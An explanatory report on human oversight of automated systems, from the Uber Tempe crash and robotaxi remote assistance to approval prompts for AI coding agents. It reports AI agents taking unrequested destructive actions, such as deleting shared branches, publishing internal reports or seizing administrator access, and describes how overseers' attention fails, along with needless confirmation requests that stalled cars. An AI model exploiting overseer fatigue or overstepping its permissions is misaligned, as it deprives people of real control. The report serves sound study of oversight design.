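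The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when a system seldom fails. Watching a television show is a choice, unlike the lapses that Mackworth measured. But Uber knew that its drivers made similar choices, because its occasional checks of in-car video had caught 18 of them breaking the rule against using phones in the 11 months to February 2018. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings.

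Uber had also removed other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the driver, with a simpler tablet, so that it could put more cars on the road. The NTSB argues that the second employee had also been a backup observer, whose presence reminded the driver to do their own job. Because of possible radar interference, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's experimental system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

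The pedestrian's behaviour also contributed, and the NTSB thought drugs had possibly impaired her judgement. But the drivers said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, so Uber could have expected this failure.

### What restores attention, and how well

Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime and sent video to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Drivers could spend at most four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure how much they improved attention.

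**Eye monitoring.** A camera would almost certainly have exposed the Tempe driver's behaviour long before the crash, but it can't show whether someone looking at the road is ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 28% still crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

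**Two-person crews.** A colleague can discourage distractions such as watching television, but may trust the same machine. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. Training about the bias and on-screen prompts to verify information had no detectable effect. If two people each miss 40% of failures independently, only 16% of failures will get past both, but the second person adds almost nothing if they miss failures because both believe the same display.

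Breaks are among the remedies with the best evidence. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Uber's two-hour limit before a break is much too long to prevent a decline that is usually complete within 35 minutes, though it should help with tiredness. Two people who swapped roles every 20 minutes would probably do better than two who watched together for two hours.

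**Active tasks.** In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people monitored automated engine controls in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. They detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then ran the engine controls by hand for 10 minutes, and afterwards detected significantly more failures than people who had only watched. Running the controls by hand could also slow the loss of skill. The extra task has to be part of the job the person oversees, because unrelated work, like the work on Uber's tablet, takes their eyes off the machine.

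Training with frequent failures makes people better at detecting failures later. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment in which people who practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, showed no decline over time. Training works best if real failures look like the rehearsed ones. An employer can also plant fake failures during real work, which keeps the overseer expecting failures and lets an inspector test whether anyone is watching.

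### Surgeons, pilots and monitors

A surgeon operating during the critical portion has most of these protections without any special measures. Each movement of the instruments produces feedback, the surgeon's understanding of the operation stays current, and doing the work maintains the surgeon's skill. The surgeon also can't stop paying attention for long, because the operation can't continue without the surgeon's work. An automated car keeps going whether or not anyone is watching, so a rule copied from surgery that requires only presence would leave out what makes the surgeon's presence useful.

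The comparison is less favorable when a resident operates and the surgeon only supervises, because the surgeon is then also a monitor. But the resident can explain what they are doing and ask for help.

Autopilots do most of the flying on most airline flights while pilots watch them, and fatal crashes are rare. This may not show that monitoring alone works, because pilots do much more than watch. They talk to controllers, change the autopilot's settings, run checklists and usually fly the take-off themselves, and they regularly rehearse failures in simulators. At cruising altitude they also often have minutes to work out what has gone wrong, whereas the Tempe driver had seconds.

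Even with these advantages, aviation has the same problems. Mosier's crews were professional pilots, and the NTSB cites research that found automation complacency in aircraft crashes and air traffic control. In an experiment the FAA published in 1978, 52 people watched a simulated, highly automated air traffic display for two hours and took significantly longer to notice signals as the session went on.

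The low crash rate also doesn't measure how much the pilots' monitoring contributes, because reliable aircraft, automatic warnings and air traffic control prevent crashes too. Aviation is good evidence that trained people can oversee automation safely when they have active work, regular practice and time to respond. It provides little evidence that one person can do so in a car or at a screen, with nothing to do but wait for a rare failure and only seconds to stop it.

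## Does a robotaxi need a person on board, or one on call?

Robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves, increasingly carry passengers with nobody from the company on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has about 4,000 driverless vehicles (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). When a vehicle's software has low confidence in what to do, it can request remote assistance, which is help over a network from a person outside the car. Some politicians would rather have a person in the driver's seat.

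Which arrangement is safer depends on how the car fails. A person on board can drive a stuck car out of a junction, and may be able to stop a car heading into a danger its software hasn't detected. A person on call can resolve a problem that the software detects early enough to request help. If a child runs into the road a few metres ahead, probably neither person can do much.

### What the person can see and do

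| Person | View | Powers | Speed | Failures the person might prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver within reach of the controls | The road itself | Steer, brake and accelerate | A few seconds, if watching | Dangers visible well ahead; blocked roads |
| Monitor in another seat | The road itself | Usually only tell the car to stop or pull over | A few seconds, if watching | Dangers that stopping would avoid |
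| Remote assistant | Camera and sensor images | Answer questions and suggest a path; sometimes move the car slowly | Seconds after a request, or much longer if there is a queue | Mistakes in situations the car has recognised as unclear; some blocked roads |

A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how little time there can be to react. On January 23, 2026, a 9-year-old got out of a car queuing near an elementary school and hurried between stopped vehicles into the road. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

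People take 2.7 seconds on average to respond when an automated car hands over control, and at 17 mph a car covers about 20 metres in that time. A monitor in the driver's seat would therefore probably have reacted too late as well. A careful driver might have slowed earlier, on seeing a line of cars outside a school, but a monitor who has watched the car drive itself all morning may not be exercising that judgement.

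Roadworks give a person on board more time to intervene, because an attentive driver can often see cones and barriers several seconds ahead. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company's cars off freeways. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A remote assistant can't help unless the car sends a request, and a car that misidentifies a closed ramp as open is unlikely to send one.

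Tesla tried the arrangement in the table's second row when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could see the road and make the car stop, but could not reach the pedals. Stopping is a good response to a closed ramp but may be a bad one in the middle lane of a freeway, where the car behind might not stop. Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in January 2026.

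A person on board is most clearly useful when the car is stuck. Anyone with a licence can move it out of the way if it has a working steering wheel. It hardly matters if they haven't watched the road for an hour, because nobody needs to notice the problem within seconds.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that run or test autonomous vehicles. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines those findings with the companies' letters. Delays are one-way signal times in milliseconds (ms).

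| Company | Delay | What remote staff may do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Not disclosed | Advise | US |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Suggest or approve a driving choice | US |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | Suggest or approve a path | US |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Advise | US |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Advise, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | US |
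| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Advise, and in rare cases move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Half in the US, half in the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Advise | US |

Most of the companies insisted that their remote staff don't drive. Aurora's specialists only give information or advice, and its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. In its letter, Waymo says its assistants don't watch any particular car. When a car sends a question, the system routes it to an available assistant with the right training, who returns to a common pool after answering. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives. Waymo also says it didn't design these requests to help avoid collisions in real time.

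Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet that stood at just over 3,000 vehicles when the company wrote to Markey. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, while Medicare allows one anaesthesiologist for every four patients. But an anaesthesiologist has to check on all four patients, whereas a Waymo assistant deals only with cars that request help. The low staffing may be adequate on a normal day, but it is almost no evidence of whether anyone would notice a car making a mistake, because the assistants' job doesn't include watching for mistakes.

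Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and, according to Tesla's letter, only after every other option has failed. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. The speed limit makes sense, since Markey's report cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 6 metres at 45 mph.

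The report also criticises the delays at companies whose staff only give advice, but this argument is weaker. Waymo's overseas signals take 100 ms longer than its domestic ones, which is a small part of the "matter of seconds" that the whole exchange takes, including the time the assistant needs to look and answer. Waiting for a free assistant could matter far more, but none of the published delays include that time.

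Remote assistants' qualifications also vary. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences and train on local US road rules, and a senior team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. The other six companies require US licences, except for a few Motional staff who can't get one because of a disability. Markey considers Waymo's policy an unprecedented risk. Assistants with foreign licences can probably tell just as well whether a cardboard box is blocking a lane, but they might be worse at recognising what an American school bus is signalling. Waymo measures how often its assistants answer correctly, so it could compare accuracy across its sites and publish the results.

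Shifts range from under eight hours at May Mobility, with a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, to 12 hours at Aurora. Long shifts are probably less harmful for people who answer questions than for people who watch a screen for a rare signal, but they could still lead to hurried answers late at night.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it isn't a useful measure of how well the cars drive, since most requests need no answer. That is partly right, because a car that requests help too often may be safer than one that never does. But the public can't judge the value of remote assistance without knowing how often an answer changed what a car did and how often the answer was wrong. Markey also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said there were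 none, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022, but only about 6% now that its cars are better at going around them. As Bainbridge predicted for automation generally, the easy cases disappear first, which leaves the remote assistants with a stranger and perhaps harder mix.

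### A wrong answer about a school bus

Eleven days before the Santa Monica crash, human help apparently made a Waymo car more dangerous. At about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

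The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car set off again and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In the formula for net harm prevented, this answer counts as harm from a mistaken intervention. The car had stopped, as the law required, and started again after a human assistant gave it false information. Markey's report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. But the assistant worked at one of Waymo's US centres, so overseas staffing and its longer delay can't explain the mistake.

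All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard works best when the car can check the advice against its own sensors. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. When a car requests help because its software can't determine whether a bus has its signals on, it can't check the answer in the same way.

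The car might have moved off even without help, so we can't conclude that it would have been safer on its own. Waymo's December 2025 recall was for a defect that could make cars drive on after first slowing or stopping for a school bus. Its cars had been passing school buses for months. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the new software was in place.

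A person at the wheel would not guarantee a better result either. Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped, and the NTSB describes all of them as ordinary passenger vehicles.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's software would wrongly pass 5% of the stopped buses it is unsure about, while its assistants wrongly wave cars past 1% of them. Asking for help would then prevent four-fifths of the violations, though every remaining one would involve a human mistake. An even safer design would account for the harm each mistake can do, since wrongly telling a car to wait holds up traffic for a minute, while wrongly waving it past could kill a child. Waymo could therefore require a second assistant to confirm that the car may pass, or keep the car where it is until the bus moves.

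### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They sent so many requests that evening that a backlog formed, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

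The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Some other accounts give a similar figure for the number of cars that stalled, but one car can stop several times.

Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

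The power cut was the worst case for a shared pool of overseers, because one cause created many requests at once. If every car in Waymo's fleet asked a question at the same moment and each answer took 20 seconds (an invented figure), each assistant would have 43 cars to answer and the last would wait 14 minutes. The power cut affected only one city, so the pool had fewer cars to serve, but a car that got through one dark junction might soon reach another and ask again.

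The jam was also harder to clear than a set of unrelated problems would have been, because some robotaxis were blocking others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. An assistant who answers one car's question and returns to the pool may never learn that the car in front is blocking it.

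Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. They later caused much of the trouble, because cars that could probably have crossed safely sat in the road waiting for permission. Whether it is safe to make a machine wait for a person depends on where it has to wait.

The company first tried to reduce the need for people by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer checks. It also told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but wouldn't say by how much, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

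California had already passed one such rule. A 2024 law known as AB 1777 requires companies, from July 2026, to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. Unlike Medicare's "immediately available", this standard sets a number, so an inspector can check it by timing a call. But San Francisco's fire department told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car even after firefighters reach them. A limit on how long a car may block an emergency route would address the harm more directly.

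A driver in each car would have prevented most of these blockages. Far fewer people, stationed around the city so that they could reach a stuck car within a few minutes, might also have prevented most of them, although they would have had to get through the same traffic.

### Minneapolis votes for a driver

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed requiring a human safety monitor in every autonomous taxi. The monitor would be a licensed driver, sit in the driver's seat and earn at least the minimum wage. Rogelberg quotes the ordinance as requiring "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration". Companies would also need a licence from the city, and the rules would take effect in October 2027.

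Timar-Wilcox (2026), in *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*, reports that the sponsors gave two reasons: traffic safety and the jobs of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers. Supporters also argued that the late starting date would give the city time to study the technology, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Only the safety argument bears on whether the requirement would be substantive.

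The proposal would be much better at clearing blocked streets than at preventing sudden collisions. The driver's seat is the right place for safety, because a person there can steer around a barrier or drive a stalled car away from a fire station. But the driver in the fatal Tempe crash had the same seat and access to the controls, and being licensed, paid and at the wheel doesn't ensure that someone watches the road.

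Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". The company can operate with people at the wheel, as it has been doing in tests in Minneapolis, but its objection is economic, and plausible. A robotaxi with a paid driver has the labour cost of an ordinary taxi plus the cost of its sensors and computers, so few companies would have a reason to offer the service. If they didn't offer it, the rule would prevent robotaxi crashes, but passengers would travel in cars with human drivers instead. Whether that is safer depends on how often, and how badly, human drivers crash compared with robotaxis.

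The council approved the ordinance on October 1, 2026. Mayor Jacob Frey, whose spokesperson had called it "a back door ban", vetoed it and explained his decision the next day in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (Longworth, 2026). The council tried to override the veto on October 15, but the vote was seven to five and an override needed nine votes (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). The requirement is therefore not in force, but its supporters say they will try again (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

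Even a successful vote might not have settled the matter, because it is unclear whether Minnesota cities have the authority to write their own laws on autonomous vehicles. The state has no such law because legislators failed to agree on one in the spring of 2026. Neighbouring St. Paul is moving more slowly and has asked its planning commission to study possible safeguards.

### Rules in other places

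Other governments have disagreed about whether driverless vehicles need a person on board. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator on board. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. When New York City gave Waymo a permit to test there in August 2025, the company had to keep a trained specialist behind the wheel. In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to expand the use of automated vehicles beyond the city. Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2017 that allows cars to drive with nobody inside and stops cities from adding their own rules.

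California mostly regulates where robotaxis may go and how the company supports them. In August 2026 it approved a large expansion of Waymo's service, including to Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The order to leave the freeways came three months later. When a fault is specific and known, such an order can be a better response than a monitor, because it takes the cars off the roads where they fail, while a monitor has to catch each failure as it happens.

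In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that let fully autonomous taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas with the city government's approval. The guidelines require at least one remote officer for every three vehicles. Less automated taxis must have a driver or safety officer on board.

At 1:3, a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo has. In the earlier example, in which every car sends a question at once, the longest wait would fall from 14 minutes to 40 seconds. The Chinese ratio therefore gives much more protection against a shared emergency, but it requires a large staff with little to do on most days. If the officers must watch their three cars continuously, they will also face all the problems of monitoring. A fixed ratio requires the same staffing in a city with reliable cars and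 good signals as in one with neither, and it doesn't reward companies for building cars that need less help.

### What the crash record can show

Driverless cars seem to crash much less than people do. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It gives a figure of 88% for San Francisco alone. These are the company's own comparisons, but a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's vehicles had a lower crash rate than cars with human drivers.

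Even Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to learn much from about deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles, so human drivers would average one or two deaths over that distance. The record may also be a poor guide to new settings such as freeways.

The data compare driverless cars with human drivers, but judging a rule like the one in Minneapolis requires comparing a driverless car with a monitor to the same car without one. If Waymo's figure is right, its cars have 10 serious crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had, and a monitor can prevent only some of those 10. In some, another vehicle may have hit a robotaxi that was doing nothing wrong. A monitor who prevented two crashes and caused one by grabbing the wheel at a bad moment would reduce the total from 10 to nine.

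A rough calculation with invented figures suggests what putting a monitor in every robotaxi might cost. If a fleet has one serious crash every 50 million miles and averages 15 mph, monitors would sit through about 3.3 million hours of driving for each serious crash. If they prevented one in five, preventing a single serious crash would take about 17 million hours and, at $16 an hour, cost about $270 million in wages. Monitors would prevent some minor crashes too, but a city could very likely save more people by spending the money on safer junctions.

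But the crash figures leave out some of the harm that a person on board could prevent. They exclude cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or keeps an ambulance waiting for 40 minutes. Low average crash rates are therefore a strong argument against putting a monitor in every car to prevent collisions, but a much weaker one against paying for people who can quickly reach and move a stuck car.

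A monitor is also more useful when the cars have a short record. A company that enters a new city, starts using freeways or makes a major change to its software doesn't yet know how often its cars will fail. Waymo already keeps people at the wheel while it tests in a new place. Those tests could supply the missing comparison. For each time a driver took over, the company could simulate what the car would have done alone, then count the crashes the driver prevented and those the driver nearly caused. Regulators could ask for those results before deciding when the driver may leave the car.

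## When should an AI agent stop and wait for a person?

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked streets while they waited for a person's permission. An AI agent that works on files or web pages can usually wait without getting in anyone's way, but people who receive many requests stop reading them carefully. An agent is probably safer if it asks only before a few steps, mainly those that nobody can undo or that reach beyond its assigned systems, and shows the person what each step would do.

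### What an approval prompt shows

An agent repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result. The software that turns the AI model's output into actions can hold an action at a checkpoint until a person answers, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). When asked, the user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this default kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

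Approval prompts often show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever instructions that file contains.

Users also read only parts of a permission prompt. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 32% check which file the request names and 25% focus on the command or title. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

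Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and users probably see plans less often. They may also reject plans as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people approved 93% of individual prompts, and the rate has since reached 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive person would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic's study with planted commands is better evidence, because testers should have blocked every dangerous command but blocked only 13.6%.

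Users' own accounts also suggest fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overestimate how careful they are. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

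If an agent asks permission for everything, users can end up turning the prompts off altogether. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. In 80 of the 290 reports of harmed files, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance.

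Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

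*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who repeatedly review code that agents submit. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot, GitHub's agent, and by 3.8 points for another agent, Devin, but hardly changed for two others. Among reviewers who dealt with more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for three of the agents, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. However, all three agents could have started writing better code over the same months, which would justify more approvals.

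People may not realise that they have stopped paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some described long exchanges in which they replied "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this" without thinking about what the agent was doing. One scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Some skipped checks on purpose because a task was unimportant. Others noticed the lapse only after an obvious failure, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist.

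The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed ones that did not, and still felt confident. Approval prompts have the same weakness, because a prompt for a disastrous command can look just like the 50 harmless ones before it.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's warning about lost skill to people who oversee AI agents. They also describe a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train agents, so if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward smooth explanations over accurate ones. Errors would then be even harder for later overseers to spot. This mechanism is plausible, but so far it is only a hypothesis.

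Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be moving from approving each step (being "in the loop") to stepping in when something looks wrong (being "on the loop").

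### When asking about everything is less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulated reviewer to model what happens when requests tire the person who answers them. A filter gives each of 125 actions by a programming agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically and the rest go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold produces more requests.

The chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is:

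r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, that chance is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

The table shows the share of actions for which asking was safest, and how many dangerous actions got through.

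| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A simpler example with invented figures shows why asking about everything can do worse. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer can review only 25. The filter is good but imperfect, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly among the requests.

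| Actions asked about | Dangerous ones among them | Average chance of stopping each | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 94% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

An agent that asks a person about only 20 of its 100 actions leaves half of the dangerous ones unreviewed. If it asks about all 100, the reviewer sees every dangerous action, but is exhausted by the time many of them arrive.

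In this model, asking about fewer actions is safer only if the filter picks out dangerous actions better than chance. If it picked 40 of the 100 actions at random, four of them would be dangerous on average, and the reviewer would stop 3.8, fewer than they would stop by reviewing all 100.

Turan's percentages don't show how many prompts a real person can handle in a day. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the simulated reviewer never recovers. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The 125 actions were deliberately hard cases, and only Turan labelled them. The assumption that people get worse as prompts accumulate is much better supported, because Anthropic's testers did get worse.

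### Which steps are critical?

If an agent asks less often, somebody has to decide which steps it should still ask about. One hospital listed the critical portions of operations for more than 1,000 procedure codes, but agents do too many different jobs for anyone to write a list for each one. A list of kinds of action is more practical, and the table gives five candidates. All the examples except the payment come from incidents at Anthropic.

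| Kind of step | Example | Weakness as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | Deleting shared versions of a project's code after a vague request to "clean up old branches" | Depends on what backups exist, as well as on the command |
| It reaches outside the assigned system | Posting an internal report on a public website | Somebody has to draw the boundary first |
| It spends a large sum | Paying a $20,000 invoice | Small payments can add up |
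| It gains a new permission | Taking full administrator access for a job that needs only to read billing data | The agent may already have too much access |
| The situation is unfamiliar | Guessing which of several similar computing jobs a user wants to cancel | The agent may not detect that it is guessing |

Irreversibility is probably the best starting point, because a person can often repair other mistakes after checking the result. But the harm from a mistake also has to be serious. Nobody can unsend an email, but an agent that asked before every routine email would soon exhaust its overseer. Reading a file changes nothing on the computer, but it can lead to a leak, which is also irreversible because nobody can make a stranger forget a password. Of the people surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 62% would never let an agent read sensitive data.

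An AI agent should stop and wait for a person when it needs new permission, because the permission can affect every later step and such requests should be rare. Software can easily apply spending limits, but a high per-purchase limit misses small purchases that the user never requested. A daily limit would catch some of these.

Unfamiliar situations are the hardest to list, because people can't write rules for what they haven't foreseen. Opinions about risk also differ. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. It labeled 45 of them safe as the "cautious" reviewer and 87 as the "pragmatic" one.

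It may also be critical for an agent to stop at the start of a task. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, 65% chose a misunderstood task or wrong direction, and 34% chose a risky or destructive command. An agent can do the wrong task without taking any step that looks dangerous. A person who has to approve the plan at the start could catch this, and people seem to examine plans more critically than commands.

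### Four ways to choose the moments

A **fixed list** of rules is predictable, and people can inspect it before the agent starts. Anthropic's automatic filter for Claude Code includes more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as causing irreversible loss or disabling security logs. A list works well for known dangers but can't adapt when an ordinary action becomes dangerous in a new setting.

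Letting the overseer decide when an agent should stop uses their knowledge of the task, as when surgeons define the critical portions of their own operations. But it also lets them cut checks to finish sooner. In Wu's survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. How closely an overseer watches an agent may therefore depend more on the overseer than on the task.

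Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting rules in advance would solve this problem. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to allow or refuse each action in turn. A second group saw only the actions that an automatic filter had flagged. A third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

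| Who or what chose the moments | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked every time | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automatic filter | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

People who set their own rules set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. When it asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two-thirds of them. The gap between people's own rules and constant asking is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between those rules and the filter is less certain. Constant asking did best, but 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 wouldn't have tired at all.

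The filter in this experiment flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them. Stopping at the right moment doesn't prevent an unrequested action if the person doesn't recognise the problem or doesn't mind it. Some of these actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were fairly harmless.

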